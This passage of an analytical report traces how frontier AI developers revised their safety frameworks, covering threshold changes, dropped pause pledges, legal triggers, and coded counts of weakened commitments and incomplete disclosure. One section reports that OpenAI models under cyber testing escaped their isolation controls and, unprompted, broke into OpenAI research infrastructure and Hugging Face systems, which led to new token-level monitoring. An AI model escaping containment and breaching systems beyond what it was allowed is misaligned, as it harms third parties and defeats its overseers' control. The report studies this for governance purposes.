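| Competitors | No provision for comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models | The comparison may inform decisions about deployment |

The first change matters most because a model may now have to speed up research before it counts as reaching the threshold. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions, but a reader could not tell from that word that this definition no longer includes a number.

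The last change gives competition a larger role. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had already said that its adoption of the framework might depend on other organisations. It added the new provision eight months after DeepSeek released R1, so its interest in competitors' actions was more than a brief reaction to that model. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together over time.

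In version 3.1, by contrast, Google DeepMind tightened ten existing commitments and loosened six, by Zhu's count. Constant pressure from Washington or from rivals to loosen frameworks would not produce this result by itself.

### Anthropic cites politics and removes its pause pledge

Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer has to pause training whenever it lacks the required security. It promises to delay development only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. It can end the delay when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

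The new policy also separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. Google DeepMind had made a similar distinction a year earlier, when it presented its security levels as advice to all developers.

In its announcement, Anthropic gives three reasons for the restructuring:

- **Unclear test results.** Anthropic found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.
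- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it says, policy moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and discussion of safety gained little traction at the federal level. It calls this an "anti-regulatory political climate".
- **Safeguards that one company can't provide.** RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic feared that its own higher safety levels might be just as hard to reach alone.

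None of the three companies cited politics when it revised its safety framework in early 2025. When Anthropic later revised its framework again, it argued that without government action, some of its promises had become unrealistic for one company to keep. It did not say that the administration asked for the change or that it wanted to please officials. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to relax a promise. But it shows that at least one developer was willing to give a political reason in public, which makes the absence of such reasons in 2025 slightly more informative, although Google and OpenAI may have been less willing to give one.

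The first reason is a lesson from practice that continues one Anthropic drew in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. The third suggests that Anthropic was also thinking about its future models. It chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels", much as it had revised the policy before releasing Claude Opus 4. None of the three reasons explains why Anthropic restructured the policy in February rather than a few months earlier or later.

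Anthropic had begun to weaken its pause pledge much earlier. In the first version of its policy, it promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. According to Zhu, the October 2024 version replaced this general promise with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", although it kept a narrower rule on pausing training. Google DeepMind weakened its own rule on pauses in February 2025. The loosening therefore began under Biden and continued under Trump, which suggests a longer-lasting cause than the political events of early 2025. A company has more reason to worry about losing ground to competitors as its models approach the point where it promised to stop.

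All three companies have stopped using increases in effective compute to trigger testing. In March 2025, Anthropic still promised a full assessment after a fourfold increase, but it dropped that trigger in version 3.0 of its framework, a year after Google DeepMind and OpenAI had dropped theirs. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months on its models' abilities, the threats they pose and the safeguards in place. Anthropic announced the new reports but did not mention the end of the compute trigger. All three companies may have found effective compute a poor guide to when a model needs testing, but none has published evidence of this.

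Anthropic added some checks in return. It requires outside experts to review its Risk Reports in certain circumstances, though it said in February that its current models did not require such a review. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

The next four versions were shorter updates, and Anthropic published a marked-up copy of each. Zhu traced every commitment in version 3.1 and found 56 of the 61 unchanged, four weakened and one added. In version 3.4, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, and 16 days later it made a matching change to the separate document it uses for legal compliance.

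### OpenAI announces a rewrite after a security breach

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company's models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that two developments had "added urgency" to its work on safeguards.

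One development was a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards turned down. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

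*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This monitoring increases the computing needed by about 20%. OpenAI now requires it when training its most capable models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

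This is much clearer evidence of a lesson from practice than OpenAI offered in April 2025, when it cited a year of experience without describing a specific failure. However, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI describes its new safety measures as part of a wider tightening of standards as its models improve, and not solely as a response to the breach. Both the breach and the Astra results came from OpenAI's own models, so the decision to rewrite also fits the view that each company revises its framework for its own reasons.

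OpenAI changed its practices well before it changed the framework. The new monitoring had covered Astra's use of tools since 7 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold and linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, which OpenAI released to selected customers on 5 November, received the same rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current safeguards again on 18 November, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a new framework by then.

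The delay makes it harder to infer a revision's cause from its publication date. Anyone who looked only at the weeks before OpenAI's next version might miss the Hugging Face breach and attribute the revision to a more recent event. The same mistake is possible with the revisions of early 2025, since problems from the previous summer or autumn may have prompted them.

OpenAI also gave two models its highest risk rating without first replacing the framework, so a major launch does not always require a revision. This fits the limited role that the o3 launch seems to have played in the April 2025 revision.

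### Do revisions now follow legal dates?

Since mid-2025, frontier developers have had legal duties about their frameworks. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must keep a safety framework and assess it at least every twelve months. They must explain how and why each new version differs from the last, and send every update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

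California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and to justify any material change publicly within 30 days. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

Six companies' first frameworks in Zhu's collection are dated between 3 and 11 February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. There was no similar cluster when SB 53 took effect. xAI published a new version two days before, but Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not revise their main frameworks between late September 2025 and late February 2026. Anthropic instead published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a legal document on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of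 its approach. The law therefore gave companies a reason to write additional documents but had little visible effect on when they revised their voluntary frameworks.

European law may have had more influence on Google DeepMind. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and version 3.0 of the company's framework came out seven weeks later. But the timing of that release also fits the company's usual interval between versions.

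The 2026 revisions also form a cluster. Six companies published ten new versions from February to early July. Four came out within 27 days in April, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Google DeepMind. That is a much shorter period than the early-2025 cluster covered, but it included only two of the original three companies. There was no summit or new law that month. Companies published an average of two new versions a month, so four in one month is hardly surprising.

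Part of the 2026 cluster may be a delayed effect of the Paris deadline. Microsoft and Meta published their first frameworks in February 2025 and revised them 12 and 14 months later. Companies that start at the same time and review their frameworks about once a year will tend to revise them close together, even without a new common cause. Regulation could reinforce this pattern. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve to match "regulatory obligations", it said.

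The law has had a clearer effect on content. The EU Code requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic added tiers for harmful manipulation to its compliance document in March 2026. OpenAI's legal document, written for regulators, lists all four risks and includes tiers for harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had earlier dropped persuasion, a closely related risk, from its voluntary framework. This suggests that OpenAI's difficulties with defining and measuring persuasion did not prevent it from setting tiers for a related risk, though a tier can be too vague to require much.

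The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 came too late to explain any of these versions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among its signers and promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord could affect OpenAI's rewrite, but OpenAI had announced the rewrite six weeks before the accord.

### Were the early-2025 changes unusual?

Zhu also measured how companies change their commitments from one version to the next. A commitment is any statement in which a company says it must, will, aims to or may do something. Zhu coded 710 of them across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, matching each old commitment with its counterpart in the new text and noting any additions.

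A change counts as material if it affects a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who has to act, or what the company discloses. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn about the change and its direction.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. The table leaves out the comparison between two xAI drafts from February 2025, which differ by a single change. The shares compare weakened with strengthened commitments and exclude additions.

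| New version | Date | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Share weakened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 82% | 22 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 94% | 10 |
| xAI | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 63% | 7 |
| Google DeepMind's FSF 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 71% | 8 |
| xAI | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 5 |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 69% | 8 |
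| Anthropic's RSP 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 93% | 26 |
| Meta | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 46% | 57 |
| Google DeepMind's FSF 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 38% | 11 |
| xAI | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 71% | 10 |
| Naver | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 73% | 9 |

Zhu traced only one of the four early-2025 revisions, OpenAI's. Its share of weakened commitments is the highest in the table, but the share for Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, is almost the same, and Anthropic's share was already 82% in October 2024. The combined share for the nine revisions after May 2025 is about 70%. Weakening was therefore common before and after early 2025, so a cause specific to those months isn't needed to explain it. OpenAI may still have had an additional reason to loosen its framework that spring. But its revision and Anthropic's version 3.0 were both complete overhauls, so their high shares may reflect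 the size of the rewrites more than their dates.

Only nine of the 41 commitments that Zhu traced from the first version of OpenAI's framework reached the second without a material change, although OpenAI said in August 2026 that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI may have meant the framework's general structure, which changed less.

The 75% figure can make the frameworks' decline look worse than it was. It leaves out new commitments, and if those are included, just under half of all material changes weakened or removed something. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it became looser in one respect and stricter in another, and weights every commitment equally, so losing a minor reporting duty counts as much as losing a promise to pause.

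Another limitation is that AI models did much of the coding. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, assisted with the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after checking 45 of them and changing one. Other checks also relied on Claude models, and no other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic's models therefore helped judge Anthropic and its competitors. The results show no obvious favouritism, though, since two of the three highest shares in the table are Anthropic's.

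The models agreed closely across repeated runs on whether a change weakened or strengthened a commitment, scoring about 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a sample of fifty entries, two other Claude models put the share of weakened commitments at 77% and 78%, compared with 85% in Zhu's final coding. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but all three codings found that most changes weakened a commitment.

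The results on disclosure are less reliable. In the eight pairs where a company published an account of its changes, Zhu found that companies did not fully identify 64% of material changes. For 34%, the company mentioned the general type of commitment but not the specific change or its direction, and for 30% it mentioned nothing relevant. The two other Claude models scored only about 0.6 for agreement with Zhu here, which is below the usual minimum. A late review of disputed entries also cut the share with no mention from 53% to 30%, and the total from 67% to 64%.

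OpenAI's account of its April 2025 revision was slightly more complete than average, but it did not fully identify 57% of the changes. The changelog also omitted that OpenAI had dropped a promise to "enable external research and government access". But incomplete explanations were not limited to early 2025. The share of changes not fully identified was 56% for Anthropic's October 2024 revision, 75% for Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and 67% for Anthropic's version 3.0.

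Companies were more open about changes that made them look better. They failed to fully identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind fully identified none of its 17 weakened commitments but three of the seven it strengthened. The overall difference almost disappears if a general mention counts as disclosure, so companies mostly mentioned what they had loosened, but only in general terms. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since staff may simply describe the changes they worked on and care about.

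SB 53 requires companies to justify revisions, but it has not visibly led them to identify their changes more fully. The share of changes that companies did not fully identify was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show that the law had any effect. A company can give a general reason for a revision without naming each commitment it has weakened. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and say whether it makes the commitment stricter or looser.
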